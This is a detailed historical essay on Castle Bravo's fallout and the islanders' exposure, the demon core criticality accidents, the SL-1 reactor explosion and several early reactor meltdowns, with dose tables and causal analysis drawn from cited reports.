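The task force was slow to react partly because it had two contradictory reports. The Rongerik monitor could show at most 0.1 rem an hour, so nobody could tell how far above that the radiation had gone, and instruments of that type often broke down. An aircraft that was supposed to be near Rongerik had reported clean air, but its crew had changed their route and were somewhere else. That evening the commanders asked for two more survey flights, but the requests sat in the command ship's radio room for about 12 hours.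 Kunkle and Ristvet think that by 9 p.m. on the first day the commanders knew enough to conclude that both atolls would need evacuating. But they had no ships standing by for an evacuation, because the Navy's Pacific command had declined to provide any.

A rough calculation suggests that a prompt rescue would have prevented only a minority of the external dose at Rongelap, and that avoiding most of it would have required evacuating the islanders before the test. Fallout is most radioactive at the start, and its dose rate decays roughly as *t*^(−1.2), where *t* is the time since the explosion. Monitors at Rongelap measured 1.4 rem an hour about 36 hours after the explosion. At that rate of decay, a person there from the 5th hour to the 51st would have received about 140 rem, close to the task force's own estimate of 130. Leaving 24 hours after the explosion would have reduced this to about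 100. The calculation is rough because ash went on falling for hours, and it doesn't include the dose from what people swallowed.

The commanders had adequate information about Ailuk, an atoll with about 400 people, and chose not to evacuate it. They expected a lifetime dose there of somewhat under 20 rem, when the limit for their own staff was 3.9 rem. Two ships were available, and Kunkle and Ristvet calculate that evacuation would have cut the dose to about a third. It would also have been risky, as it was at Utirik, where sailors ferried people through heavy surf on a life raft. Even so, it is hard to see why islanders who had not agreed to be exposed should have had a higher limit than the people running the test.

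### Doses, illness and one disputed death

The table gives estimates of the radiation people received from outside the body. The low and high figures come from different reconstructions.

| Place | People | Dose in rem |
|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 | 130–175 |
| Ailinginae | 18 | 69–80 |
| Rongerik | 28 American servicemen | 78 |
| Utirik | 154 | 14–17 |
| *Lucky Dragon* | 23 | Uncertain; about 300 in one estimate |

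Many of the Rongelap evacuees had nausea, and their skin and eyes itched and burned. Over the following weeks they developed skin lesions and lost hair, and their white blood cell counts fell. None of them died in this acute phase.

Their thyroid glands received much more, because the thyroid concentrates radioactive iodine, which people took in from fallout in their food and water. In 2010, Simon, Bouville and colleagues estimated that adults on Rongelap received an internal thyroid dose of about 760 rem, and young children about three times as much (*Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands Associated with Exposure*).

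The people of Rongelap returned home in 1957, although doctors had recommended no further exposure for at least 12 years and radiation on the island was still about eight times the normal background. They left again in 1985 because of the remaining contamination.

Aikichi Kuboyama, the *Lucky Dragon*'s radio operator, died on 23 September 1954. Brookings gives the cause as acute radiation poisoning. American doctors at the time blamed his treatment, which included at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma, and Kunkle and Ristvet record that he died of complications from a blood infection. Two-thirds of the crew caught infectious hepatitis, so treatment plausibly did some of the harm. But the American doctors worked for a body sponsored by the government whose test had exposed him. He needed treatment only because of the fallout, so it seems right to count his death as a consequence of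 the test either way.

There are only projections for cancer. Simon and colleagues, mainly at the US National Cancer Institute, estimated how much of each of 63 radioactive substances every test dropped on each atoll. They used radiation readings from the time, soil measurements, and iodine in urine that doctors collected from exposed adults about two weeks after Bravo. From these they calculated doses to four organs by age and year, then applied standard figures for the cancer risk per unit of dose.

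All the tests in the Marshall Islands together are projected to cause about 170 extra cancers among more than 25,000 people, who would have had about 10,600 cancers anyway. The extra cancers are 1.6 percent of the total. *How a U.S. Bomb Test Became a Nuclear Disaster* (Popular Mechanics, 2026) reports a projected share of 55 percent for the 82 people on Rongelap and Ailinginae, which means that fallout would have more than doubled the number of cancers in that group.

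Nobody can check these projections against a count, because the Marshall Islands have no reliable record of cancers going back to the tests. Simon and colleagues note that there has never been a broad study of cancer among the islanders. The closest is a thyroid survey from the 1990s, described in *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2007). It screened 3,709 people born before Bravo and found 30 thyroid cancers, but that total cannot by itself show how many were due to fallout. The projections use risk figures from other exposed populations, and the 55 percent is only an expectation because the group of 82 people is so small.

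It is also unclear how many of the 170 cancers Bravo caused. The institute's researchers concluded that essentially all the fallout dose in the northern atolls came from Bravo, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017). Bravo's share was smaller further south, and at Kwajalein it contributed only about an eighth of the fallout dose from the Castle series.

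### Whether 6 megatons would have been safe

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even if Bravo had only reached its forecast yield, because the size of a mushroom cloud depends only weakly on the bomb's yield. They cite the Union test, whose yield of 6.9 megatons was close to Bravo's forecast. After ten minutes, Union's cloud was 45 miles wide, compared with 75 miles for Bravo's.

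The other Castle tests partly support them. Yankee had nine-tenths of Bravo's yield, but a person staying on Rongelap would have received only 1.7 rem from it, compared with 180 from Bravo. Koon, with less than a hundredth of Yankee's yield, would have given the same person 5 or 6 rem. Koon and Bravo exploded on land, while Yankee exploded on a barge in the lagoon, which throws up less solid debris. The winds also differed. Yield was therefore not the main factor in how much fallout reached Rongelap.

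But contamination does not always cause serious harm. Union would have given a person on Rongelap 3.4 rem, which was within the limit for the task force's own staff. A 6-megaton Bravo on the same reef would have made 40 percent as much radioactive debris as the actual explosion, if fission had supplied the same share of its energy. If that debris had spread in the same pattern, the people of Rongelap would have received about 50 rem instead of 130.

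The fallout pattern would have been smaller, though, which could have made a large difference. Judging by winds measured just before the explosion, the centre line of the fallout passed about 45 miles from Rongelap. A cloud 100 miles wide extends that far, but one 60 percent as wide, as Union's was relative to Bravo's, extends only about 30 miles from its centre. Kunkle and Ristvet favour a reconstruction that puts the inhabited islands at the extreme edge of the fallout, so they may be too sure that a smaller explosion would have hit the islands hard. On these rough figures, the lithium error at least doubled the dose, and without it Rongelap might not have received a dangerous one.

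Even so, a correct yield forecast would probably not have stopped the test. The task force's policy was to protect people against the highest possible yield, and its planners still expected the islands to be safe. The trapping theory even made a bigger bomb look safer, since it would lift more of its debris high enough to be trapped. Elbert Pate, the task force's weather officer, had used that argument in 1953 to propose relaxing the rules on wind direction, but his superiors kept them. Correcting the fallout model would have changed more. Kunkle and Ristvet show that adding the cloud's true width to the planners' pre-test exclusion area puts both Rongelap and Rongerik inside it.

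The wind was less to blame than people usually say, including the officials who told the public that it had shifted. The low winds that caused concern at the midnight briefing hardly mattered, because debris at that height soon sank into the trade winds, which carried it back towards Bikini. Higher up, the wind was about 10 degrees off the forecast, in the wrong direction. At Rongelap's distance that is about 22 miles, enough to matter near the edge of a cloud. But an error of 10 degrees was normal for such forecasts, and the plan should have allowed for it.

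Wellerstein considers the disaster entirely avoidable, despite the uncertainty about yield and weather. This seems right for the islanders, because evacuating the nearest atolls in advance, as the planners had done at Ujelang before the Mike test, would have spared them most of the harm. Evacuation would not have helped the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a boat that the task force's aircraft had missed in their radar search of the area.

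## Chain reactions controlled by hand: the demon core and the SL-1 reactor

Unlike Bravo's firing crew, who set off their bomb from a shielded bunker, the physicists who studied the plutonium for earlier bombs stood within arm's reach of it. One died in 1945 and another in 1946, each after something slipped. In 1961 three servicemen died at a small reactor in Idaho, apparently because one of them pulled up a control rod. In all three accidents, someone was moving by hand the part that determined whether a chain reaction would start, with no physical stop to limit the movement.

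### How the physicists tested plutonium

A bare sphere of plutonium loses many of its neutrons through its surface. A reflector is a layer of material that bounces some of them back, which raises the multiplication factor *k* without adding plutonium. Harry Daghlian, a young physicist at Los Alamos, was testing a reflector made of tungsten carbide bricks. According to the Nuclear Museum, the reflector was meant to lower the mass of plutonium needed for a chain reaction. Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues reanalysed the wartime measurements with modern computer methods in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), and consider them necessary to the success of the Manhattan Project.

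Daghlian's plutonium was a 6.2-kilogram sphere, about 9 centimetres across and thinly coated with nickel. The experimenter put a weak neutron source near it, added the reflector piece by piece and watched the neutron counters. Below criticality, the assembly multiplies the source's neutrons by roughly 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. The count therefore climbs steeply only when the assembly is nearly critical. Once plutonium is critical, a further rise in *k* of only about 0.2 percent makes it prompt critical.

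The physicists knew these experiments were dangerous but still chose to do them by hand. *What Has Happened to the Survivors* (Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz, 1979) explains that Los Alamos had no remote-control mechanism that its scientists trusted. They feared that if one failed, it could cause a small nuclear explosion, and they believed a meticulous person could do the work with very little exposure to radiation. They went on to do hundreds of these experiments safely, but the method depended on nobody's hand ever slipping.

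### Daghlian's brick

Two experiments with the bricks went well on 21 August 1945. A third, with five bricks on each side, was scheduled for the next morning, but Daghlian began it at 9:55 that night. The only other person in the laboratory was a guard, who sat 10 to 12 feet away with his back to the assembly, reading a newspaper.

Daghlian had stacked four layers and was bringing over the final brick of the fifth when he noticed the neutron count rising fast. He tried to pull the 4.4-kilogram brick away, but it slipped out of his hand and landed in the middle of the assembly. He pushed it off at once, then stayed for at least ten minutes, partly dismantling the stack. When he reached hospital half an hour after the accident, his hands were swollen and numb. He died on 15 September.

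The counters had worked, and Daghlian had read them correctly. But to respond, he had to move a heavy brick directly above the plutonium, the worst place to drop it.

He worked alone, at night and ahead of schedule, which seems reckless now, but it is not clear that he broke a written rule. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, mentions a ban on doing hazardous experiments alone only as something the laboratory introduced afterwards.

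### Slotin's screwdriver

Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using the same sphere with a reflector of two hollow beryllium hemispheres, the lower of which held the sphere. Lowering the upper hemisphere kept more neutrons inside, and closing the gap completely would take the plutonium past prompt criticality. Inch-thick aluminium spacers could hold the hemispheres apart.

Slotin was about to leave for the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini. On the afternoon of 21 May his successor, Alvin Graves, later the scientific director of Castle Bravo, asked for a demonstration. Slotin replied that he lacked the materials, then remembered that there were plutonium cores in the building and offered to do it "in about two minutes". The physicist Raemer Schreiber joked that in that case he would leave. Schreiber recalled this a week later in a memo that Malenfant reprints.

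Accounts of the next few minutes differ. Hempelmann and colleagues write that Slotin removed the shims, rested one edge of the upper hemisphere on the lower one and held up the opposite edge with a screwdriver, which slipped as he was working it out. According to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, the guard, Patrick Cleary, remembered Slotin prying the hemispheres apart to take out a spacer when the lower one tilted and all the spacers fell out. Schreiber, who was working about 15 feet away and only glancing over, thought that Slotin had left wedges in place and that they had failed. Repeating the experiment can't settle the question, because Slotin kept no record of the exact arrangement. Even the position of his hands would have mattered, since the human body reflects neutrons.

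Schreiber saw a blue flash as the radiation ionised the air, and felt a wave of heat. Slotin threw off the upper hemisphere within a few tenths of a second. About 3 × 10¹⁵ nuclei had split, releasing some 90 kilojoules, roughly enough to bring a cup of water to the boil. The plutonium was undamaged, but Slotin had received a fatal dose.

For the first few days Slotin had little more than sore hands and some nausea. Then his digestive system stopped working, and by the sixth day he had almost no white blood cells. He died on 30 May, in the bed where Daghlian had died.

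There is also disagreement about whether Slotin broke the rules. APS News' *May 21, 1946* (2014) reports that he habitually removed the shims, and that Enrico Fermi had warned him he would be "dead within a year" if he continued. Schreiber insisted that Slotin was not criminally negligent, arguing that the existing rules were "nominally complied with" and that everyone in the room who understood the work had accepted the procedure by keeping quiet. Schreiber was one of them, so he had some reason to be lenient. Malenfant is much harsher about both the experiment and the managers who allowed it, citing the cluttered room, the presence of people with no part in the work, and the lack of a plan. Both men could be right if the rules were so minimal that even this experiment complied with them. The one clear rule to result from Daghlian's death was against working alone, and Slotin had seven other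 people with him.

### The earlier warnings

Los Alamos had already had several smaller incidents with much the same cause. In 1945 the physicist Robert Wilson watched a colleague stack cubes of uranium hydride beside a neutron counter that had lost its power supply. When they got it working, it showed that a few more cubes would have taken the stack past criticality. Wilson complained angrily to Oppenheimer but let the matter drop because he had to leave for the Trinity test the next day. APS News quotes him as believing that he might have saved two lives if he had pursued it. That June, water leaked into a box of uranium cubes and started a chain reaction that irradiated three people. The apparatus had no emergency shutdown, and its inlet and drain valves were 15 feet apart.

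The physicists also knew of a safer way to work. Malenfant describes in *Criticality Safety* a Los Alamos machine called the Dragon, which dropped a slug of uranium through a larger assembly, making the two prompt critical for about a thousandth of a second. Its operators released the slug with a cord from behind a wall of concrete blocks. Twice the burst was larger than they expected and the slug stuck, but nobody received more than about 25 rads. Daghlian and Slotin had both taken part in these experiments.

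This fits the gradual-failure view in one respect, since small failures came before the fatal ones. But the laboratory kept assembling critical masses by hand until Slotin's accident, and only then switched to remote control.

### The bystanders

Hempelmann and colleagues followed most of the survivors for decades. The doses in the table are in rads, which measure the energy the body absorbs. Neutrons do more harm per rad than gamma rays, and the rem is a unit that accounts for this difference. Daghlian received about 510 rem and Slotin about 2,100 rem.

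| Person | Neutrons, rads | Gamma rays, rads | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daghlian | 200 | 110 | Died after 25 days |
| Guard, 1945 | 8 | 0.1 | Died of leukaemia in 1978, aged 62 |
| Slotin | 1,000 | 114 | Died after 9 days |
| Graves | 166 | 26 | Ill for six months; fatal heart attack about 20 years later |
| Technician, 54 | 51 | 11 | No early symptoms; died at 83, after severe anaemia |
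| Soldier, 21 | 33 | 9 | Killed in the Korean War |
| Graduate, 23 | 12 | 4 | Died of leukaemia in 1965, aged 42 |
| Man, 36 | 9 | 3 | Healthy in 1978 |
| Man, 23 | 7 | 2 | Healthy in 1978 |

An eighth survivor refused to take part. Slotin's body partly shielded Graves, who was standing behind him.

Hempelmann and colleagues think that radiation probably caused both deaths from leukaemia. Two cases among so few people are striking, but the guard's brother also died of leukaemia, so a family susceptibility may have contributed. Graves's thyroid had almost disappeared, probably because of the radiation. The resulting high cholesterol may have brought on his heart disease, though his father had also had a heart attack young. At least two people died soon after the accidents, and the total number of deaths caused by them could be four or five.

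The sphere became known as the demon core. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Death of Louis Slotin*, Wellerstein found documents showing that Los Alamos melted it down in the summer after Slotin's death and recast it for another weapon. APS News instead repeats an old story that the core exploded in a test at Bikini weeks after Slotin died.

### A reactor for remote bases

SL-1 was the prototype of a small reactor that the US military wanted for remote sites such as radar stations. The main source on its history is *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the report of an investigating board set up by the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the reactor. SL-1 first ran in August 1958, at the government's reactor testing station in Idaho, and normally produced 3 megawatts of heat. A company, Combustion Engineering, managed it from 1959, but servicemen operated it around the clock, usually without a company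 supervisor at night. Officials thought that adding one would defeat part of the project's purpose, which was to see how a purely military crew would manage.

Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into a reactor's core stops the chain reaction and pulling them out allows it to start. SL-1 had only five. Its designers had kept the core small, with 40 fuel elements in a space for 59, and the central rod had a very large effect on the reaction. The board concluded that pulling out this rod could have made SL-1 critical at any time since it first started up, even with the other four fully inserted.

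The reactor also held more uranium than it needed at first, so it could run for three years without refuelling. To balance the surplus, the designers added boron, which absorbs neutrons and is used up along with the fuel. They had meant to mix the boron into the fuel, but that proved difficult, and to save time they welded thin boron strips to the sides of the fuel elements.

The boron strips bent and crumbled. In August 1960 inspectors found large pieces missing, and some fuel elements were wedged so tightly that lifting them out by hand broke off more. A review recommended ending the inspections and continuing to run the reactor. By a rough estimate, 18 percent of the boron was gone. In November the operators added strips of cadmium, another neutron absorber, to compensate. With all its rods in, the reactor was then about 3 percent below criticality, or roughly four dollars of reactivity,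 compared with 3.5 to 4 percent when it was new. The loss of boron made the reactor somewhat easier to start by accident, but the danger from the central rod was part of the original design.

The rods were also sticking. Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?*, an essay by a former supervisor of military nuclear plants, counts more than 80 cases in the operating logs, over 30 of them in the last two months. On 20 December the plant superintendent ordered every shift to move all the rods through their full travel to keep them from sticking. When the crew shut the reactor down on 23 December, three of the five rods did not fall properly and motors had to drive them in, but the central rod fell cleanly in 0.81 seconds.

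Combustion Engineering's project manager later testified that he did not know of these log entries. The company had not done a full safety review since it took over in February 1959, and staff from the commission's Idaho office visited regularly but did not inspect nuclear safety. The board judged that a prudent operator would not have let the reactor continue operating without a thorough review.

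### The night of 3 January 1961

During the shutdown, workers removed the rods' drive mechanisms to put instruments into the core. On 3 January the evening shift of three men, one of them a trainee, had to reconnect the drives. The reactor was due to restart the next day.

For each drive, somebody had to lift the rod about 4 inches by hand so that a clamp could hold it while he or another man fitted a nut and washer. The training procedure limited the lift to 4 inches during disassembly but gave no reason. For reassembly, the men had little more than an instruction to reverse the steps. Nobody was in the control room watching the neutron instruments.

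At about 9 p.m. the central rod rose about 20 inches. According to Atomic Insights, the reactor would have become critical with the rod at about 16.7 inches, and by 20 inches a violent power surge was well underway. The board estimated that the rod was moving at about 24 inches a second. At that speed, it would have covered the last 3.3 inches in about a seventh of a second.

The power was now multiplying 2.7-fold every 4 milliseconds, fast enough to rise from one watt to 20 gigawatts in less than a tenth of a second. It peaked at about 20 gigawatts, more than 6,000 times the reactor's normal output. Heat and steam then stopped the reaction. In total it had released about 130 megajoules, no more than SL-1 normally produced in 45 seconds.

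This energy destroyed the reactor because it was released almost at once. Steam drove the water above the core up into the vessel's lid as a single mass, an effect called water hammer. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 thru July 1962* puts the pressure at up to 10,000 pounds per square inch, which threw the vessel about 9 feet into the air. The explosion killed two of the men immediately. The third died about two hours later of a head injury.

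Rescuers measured radiation of up to 1,000 roentgens an hour beside the reactor, enough to give a fatal dose in well under an hour. The victims' belongings helped show that the explosion was nuclear, because neutrons had made a gold ring and the copper in a cigarette lighter radioactive.

Engineers at the same testing station had started the 1954 surge in BORAX-I by ejecting a control rod, and that surge released about as much energy as SL-1's. The results were available while designers were still working on the Army's prototype, but they gave it a central rod that a man could pull out by hand.

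### Why the rod went up

The board reported in May 1961, before anyone could take the reactor apart. It could not determine what had started the explosion, but considered a large, fast movement of the central rod the most likely cause. The General Electric investigators who later dismantled the reactor found the rod jammed in its casing at a position that matched a 20-inch withdrawal. They concluded that only a person lifting the rod could explain the evidence.

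Investigators also had a replica built, with a rod of the same weight, and asked men of different strengths to lift it. Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* reports that most did so with little difficulty. The board had thought that the rod's speed was close to the most a person could achieve, and the test removed that doubt. It showed that a man could have lifted the rod that fast, but it could not show why he did.

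The board's preferred explanation was that the rod had stuck and then come free while somebody was pulling hard on it. That would explain why the rod rose five times as high as the job required, and faster than anyone would have chosen to lift it. The logs make sticking plausible for the rods in general, but less so for this one, which had dropped cleanly eleven days earlier. Witnesses told the board that it had never given trouble, though the logs recorded at least one occasion when it did not fall freely. Atomic Insights adds that, judging by the parts found, the men had nearly finished with the central rod and only had to lower it. That weakens the theory but does not rule it out, because somebody presumably still had to take the rod's weight to release the clamp.

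The essay proposes instead that the men were exercising the rod to stop it sticking at the next start-up, as they had been doing with motors in December, and did not realise how dangerous this was. It calls this account conjecture. But when investigators asked other members of the military crew whether they knew that removing the central rod would make the reactor critical, they said of course they did, and that they had often talked about pulling it out if the Russians ever overran their radar station. If the men handling the rod knew this too, they are unlikely to have pulled it up 20 inches as routine maintenance, unless they misjudged how far was safe.

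That answer also bears on the theory that one of the men lifted the rod deliberately, to kill himself or a colleague. It shows that a crewman could have known how to do it. But even if he knew that the reactor would go critical, he might not have known that it would explode, and the other men would probably have questioned anyone who was getting ready to heave on the rod. The board found no evidence of sabotage.

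Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* concludes that scientific evidence could not show whether a deliberate act or a stuck rod caused the accident. The rod's final position, its speed and the damage would have been the same in either case. A stuck rod seems the least far-fetched explanation, since it requires neither a motive nor a serious misjudgement, but the direct evidence for it is weak.

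The reason the rod was raised too far has limited bearing on reactor design. The board noted that a mechanical limit on the rod's travel would have prevented the accident it had in mind. Such a limit would have worked equally well against a mistake and made a deliberate act much harder. The commission's own remedy, announced to Congress that June, was that no future reactor should be able to go critical through the movement of a single rod.

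### Familiarity, thin margins and no time to react

Daghlian and Slotin were experienced researchers repeating work they had done before, and two of the three men at SL-1 were qualified operators who had reassembled the drives at least four times. Each success made the job seem more ordinary but gave them little idea of how close they had come to the threshold. The board suspected that the SL-1 crew had less supervision because their managers regarded handling the rods as routine. After Slotin's death, Schreiber doubted that new rules would prevent more accidents, and suggested moving people off such work as soon as they stopped being nervous about it.

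At Los Alamos the safety margin was necessarily thin because the experiment was meant to approach criticality. The margin at SL-1 looked wide, since the men were supposed to lift the rod 4 inches and the reactor would not go critical until nearly 17. But the rod was moving so fast that it covered the distance between those two points in about half a second, hardly long enough for a man pulling with all his strength to notice that something was wrong and stop.

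Faster instruments would not have helped Slotin either. Schreiber thought that no safety device he had seen at Los Alamos could have acted in time, and he warned that remote control alone might have led to a real explosion if nothing had separated the parts quickly. He wrote that in this experiment Slotin himself "was that safety device". Slotin separated the parts about as fast as a person can, which probably spared the others a larger dose, but by then he had already received his own dose.

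Gravity made the Los Alamos experiments more dangerous. Daghlian's brick and Slotin's hemisphere were both above the plutonium, so dropping either one brought the assembly closer to a chain reaction. Malenfant recommends the opposite arrangement, in which the failure of any part, or its weight alone, pulls the assembly apart. SL-1 already had a version of this, since a rod that moved freely would fall back into the core when a man let go of it. This protected the crew if someone dropped a rod, but not if someone pulled it up too far.

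## Unexpected behaviour in other early reactors

SL-1's designers would have predicted the effect of raising its central rod, but several other early reactors behaved in ways that nobody had foreseen or that engineers only partly understood. Five of these reactors partially melted down between 1952 and 1969, though none of the accidents caused an immediate death.

In most reactor designs, a rise in temperature slows the chain reaction, an effect called negative feedback. With positive feedback, heat speeds up the reaction, which produces still more heat. *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Thompson and Beckerley, 1964) lists positive feedback as an important factor in three of the five accidents: those at NRX, EBR-I and the Sodium Reactor Experiment.

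### NRX: losing water that held the reaction back

NRX was a 30-megawatt research reactor at Chalk River, about 125 miles from Ottawa. Heavy water around the fuel kept the chain reaction going, and ordinary water cooled it. Ordinary water absorbs some neutrons, so losing it would speed up the reaction. The designers allowed for this when they decided how strong the 12 shut-off rods had to be. Before the accident, Bennett Lewis, who directed research for the company that ran NRX, had told readers of *Physics Today* that the reactor was "thermally stable", explaining that it became less reactive as it heated up. That could only hold while the cooling water stayed in place.

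On 12 December 1952, staff at the NRX reactor were preparing to compare used fuel with fresh fuel at very low power. They had reduced the water supply to some fuel rods, and only air cooled one rod. *The Accident to the NRX Reactor on December 12, 1952* (Lewis, 1953), the official account, describes what followed.

An operator in the basement opened the wrong valves, and compressed air lifted at least three shut-off rods, which turned on red lights in the control room. The supervisor went down and reset the valves, and the lights went out. But a red light showed only that a rod was fully up, and two or three rods had slipped just far enough to turn off their lights and then stuck. A safety circuit should have prevented anyone from raising more rods until these were fully down, but it was out of use because its switches were faulty.

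The supervisor then phoned his assistant and told him to press buttons 4 and 1, when he meant 4 and 3. Button 1 raised four more rods. The assistant had to put down the phone to reach both buttons, so the supervisor could not correct himself.

The power began to double about every two seconds. After 20 seconds the assistant tried to drop the four rods, but only one fell, and that one took about a minute and a half to fall. Even so, the power was on course to level off at about 20 megawatts, which NRX could normally have handled. At 17 megawatts the water in the poorly cooled rods boiled away, and the reaction sped up again. The power reached 60 to 90 megawatts before a physicist threw the switch that drained the heavy water and stopped the reaction.

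According to *The Chalk River Accident in 1952* (Cross, 1980), about 20 fuel rods overheated and melted. A million gallons of cooling water carried about 10,000 curies of long-lived radioactive material into the basement (a curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second). Between 8,000 and 30,000 curies of short-lived material went up the chimney. Nobody was hurt, and the estimated dose at the nearest inhabited place downwind, 12 miles away, was less than a thousandth of a rem. The reactor took 14 months to rebuild.

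The designers had planned for a loss of cooling water, but apparently not for a power surge during an experiment that left part of the core with too little cooling. Lewis doubted that more safety equipment would solve the problem. People joked that NRX had 900 devices for shutting it down and only one for starting it up, and he worried that adding more might complicate the operators' work and cause a different accident. He suggested keeping one group of shut-off rods raised during such experiments, ready to drop. The operator's first mistake would then have started the reaction, but the raised rods would have stopped it and alerted everyone to the stuck ones.

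### EBR-I: fuel that bent inwards

Argonne National Laboratory ran EBR-I, the first Experimental Breeder Reactor, at the same Idaho testing station as SL-1. It had a uranium core the size of a football and a liquid-metal coolant. After engineers installed a second core in 1954, they noticed that positive feedback had increased, and they ran tests to find out why. Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024) reports that Argonne's director, Walter Zinn, had the coolant flow stopped and the automatic shutdown disconnected so that the fuel could get hot enough for the tests. He warned the Atomic Energy Commission that a badly timed shutdown could melt the core.

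On 29 November 1955 the operator of the EBR-I reactor ordered a shutdown, but an assistant misunderstood and inserted the slow control rods instead of triggering the fast mechanism. The operator pressed the correct button himself about two seconds late. By then the power was growing 2.7-fold in less than a second. Kittel, Novick and Buchanan, in *The EBR-I Meltdown*, found that 40 to 50 percent of the core had melted. Staff left the building when radiation alarms sounded, and nobody received more than a trivial dose.

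The fuel rods were hotter on the side facing the centre of the core, so that side expanded more. This made the rods bow inwards and brought the uranium closer together. Touran (2022) describes an opposing effect, in which the plate holding the tops of the rods also bent as it warmed and spread them apart. If the power rose quickly, the fuel heated up before the plate did, and the inward bowing outweighed the spreading. The reactor could therefore look safe in slow, well-cooled operation even though a fast rise in power was dangerous.

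Later designers left the tops of the rods free, which removed both effects. But these effects may not fully explain the accident. Twenty years later, *The EBR-I Incident* (Lellouche, 1975) showed that the measurements fitted much better if the coolant had also added positive feedback in the final stages.

EBR-I partly supports the gradual-failure view, because the engineers noticed a small anomaly and investigated it before anyone built a larger reactor on the same principle. But the investigation destroyed the core and came close to causing a worse accident. According to a later reconstruction, the reactor got about 84 percent of the way from criticality to prompt criticality.

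### Blocked coolant in California, Michigan and Switzerland

The Sodium Reactor Experiment, in the hills north-west of Los Angeles, used liquid sodium as its coolant. In 1959 an organic fluid leaked into the sodium from a pump seal and broke down into residues that clogged some of the cooling channels. On 13 July the power rose sharply. The operators shut the reactor down, could not find the cause, and started it up again. They kept running it, with interruptions, until 26 July, and then discovered that 13 of its 43 fuel elements were damaged. Nobody was hurt at the time, but people still dispute how much radioactivity escaped. The gradual-failure view relies on early warnings like this power surge, but the operators continued to run the reactor for almost two weeks after it.

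*Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* (Tardiff, 1962) describes how, in April 1960, staff at the Westinghouse Testing Reactor in Pennsylvania cut the coolant flow to about a third to see when the water would start to boil. One fuel element melted, probably because of a manufacturing defect, and steam in its blocked channels slowed the reaction, reducing the power from 38 to 17 megawatts. The operators didn't recognise the drop as a sign of damage and pulled out control rods to bring the power back up. They shut the reactor down only after radiation alarms went off. Nobody received an excessive dose.

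At Fermi 1, a breeder reactor on Lake Erie near Detroit, a safety feature caused the blockage. Late in the design, engineers added zirconium plates beneath the core so that molten fuel would spread out in a meltdown instead of collecting into a critical mass. In October 1966, while operators were gradually raising the power, a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity, and nobody was hurt. Lewis had feared that adding more protection could cause this sort of accident.

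The Swiss built their experimental power reactor in a rock cavern at Lucens and cooled it with carbon dioxide gas. During a shutdown, water that had leaked into the gas circuit corroded the metal around some of the fuel. When operators restarted the reactor on 21 January 1969, corrosion debris blocked the gas flow. Fuel melted, and a pressure tube burst. The accident badly contaminated the cavern and the reactor never ran again, but little radioactivity escaped and nobody was hurt.

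Known nuclear physics could explain all three failures. Engineers knew that fuel melts without coolant, but they had not anticipated the particular leak, loose part or patch of corrosion that would cut off the supply. Testing the core alone would probably not have revealed these problems, because each started elsewhere in the plant.

### Reactors that engineers meant to damage

BORAX-I, the Idaho reactor that blew apart in July 1954, began as a test of negative feedback. Samuel Untermyer, an Argonne scientist, believed that if the water in a reactor boiled, the steam bubbles would slow and stop the reaction on their own. His team ran more than 200 experiments over 14 months, often by pulling out a control rod, and each time the reactor shut itself down before its fuel melted. The team then decided to push the reactor beyond its safe limits.

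The forecast of 80 megajoules for the last test was wrong because it extrapolated from very few measurements. Dietrich (1955), in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients*, calls the predictions "considerably too low" and blames the uncertainty of extrapolation. The power rose slightly more slowly than forecast, growing 2.7-fold every 2.6 milliseconds instead of every 2.0 to 2.5, so the main error was in how much energy the reactor would release before steam stopped it. Most of the fuel melted, rather than the few plates expected.

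The precautions allowed for a much worse outcome than the team had forecast. The crew worked from a trailer half a mile away and kept everyone else at about the same distance. Zinn had considered a worst case in which the site would be unusable for weeks. The meteorologist postponed the test on 21 July because the wind was wrong. The next day, smoke bombs showed the wind direction, police stood ready to close the highway, and drivers warmed up evacuation buses. The explosion threw pieces of fuel 200 to 300 feet, about a tenth of the distance to the trailer. At Bravo, four months earlier, the planners had relied on a theory of fallout to decide who was safe. The BORAX-I team kept people far enough away that they would have been out of the explosion's reach even if the team's prediction had been badly wrong.

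In 1962, engineers in Idaho ran a similar test on a reactor called SPERT-I, using a burst of power somewhat gentler than BORAX-I's. The nuclear reaction went almost exactly as they had predicted, but about 15 milliseconds after it ended, molten fuel met water and caused a steam explosion that destroyed the core. Thompson and Beckerley count SPERT-I as destroyed on purpose, but the experimenters had not expected such a violent explosion. They had seen no sign in the milder tests that their extrapolation would fail.

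### Why so few people were hurt

Thompson and Beckerley report that by 1964 accidents and tests had destroyed or seriously damaged nine reactor cores, two of them deliberately, without seriously harming the public. Chain-reaction accidents of all kinds had killed eight people. The deaths had little to do with how much energy an accident released.

| Accident or test | Energy released, megajoules | Where the nearest people were | Immediate deaths |
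|---|---|---|---|
| NRX, 1952 | About 4,000 | In the building, behind shielding | 0 |
| BORAX-I, 1954 | 135 | Half a mile away | 0 |
| SL-1, 1961 | About 130 | On or beside the reactor | 3 |
| Vinča, Yugoslavia, 1958 | 80 | In the room with an unshielded reactor | 1 |
| EBR-I, 1955 | About 14 | In the building, behind shielding | 0 |
| Slotin's experiment, 1946 | 0.09 | Touching the assembly | 1 |

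BORAX-I and SL-1 make the clearest comparison because they released nearly equal amounts of energy. At Vinča, the reactor itself was undamaged. Two detectors had reached the top of their range, so they showed a steady reading while the power climbed. The six people in the room realised what was happening only when one of them smelled ozone.

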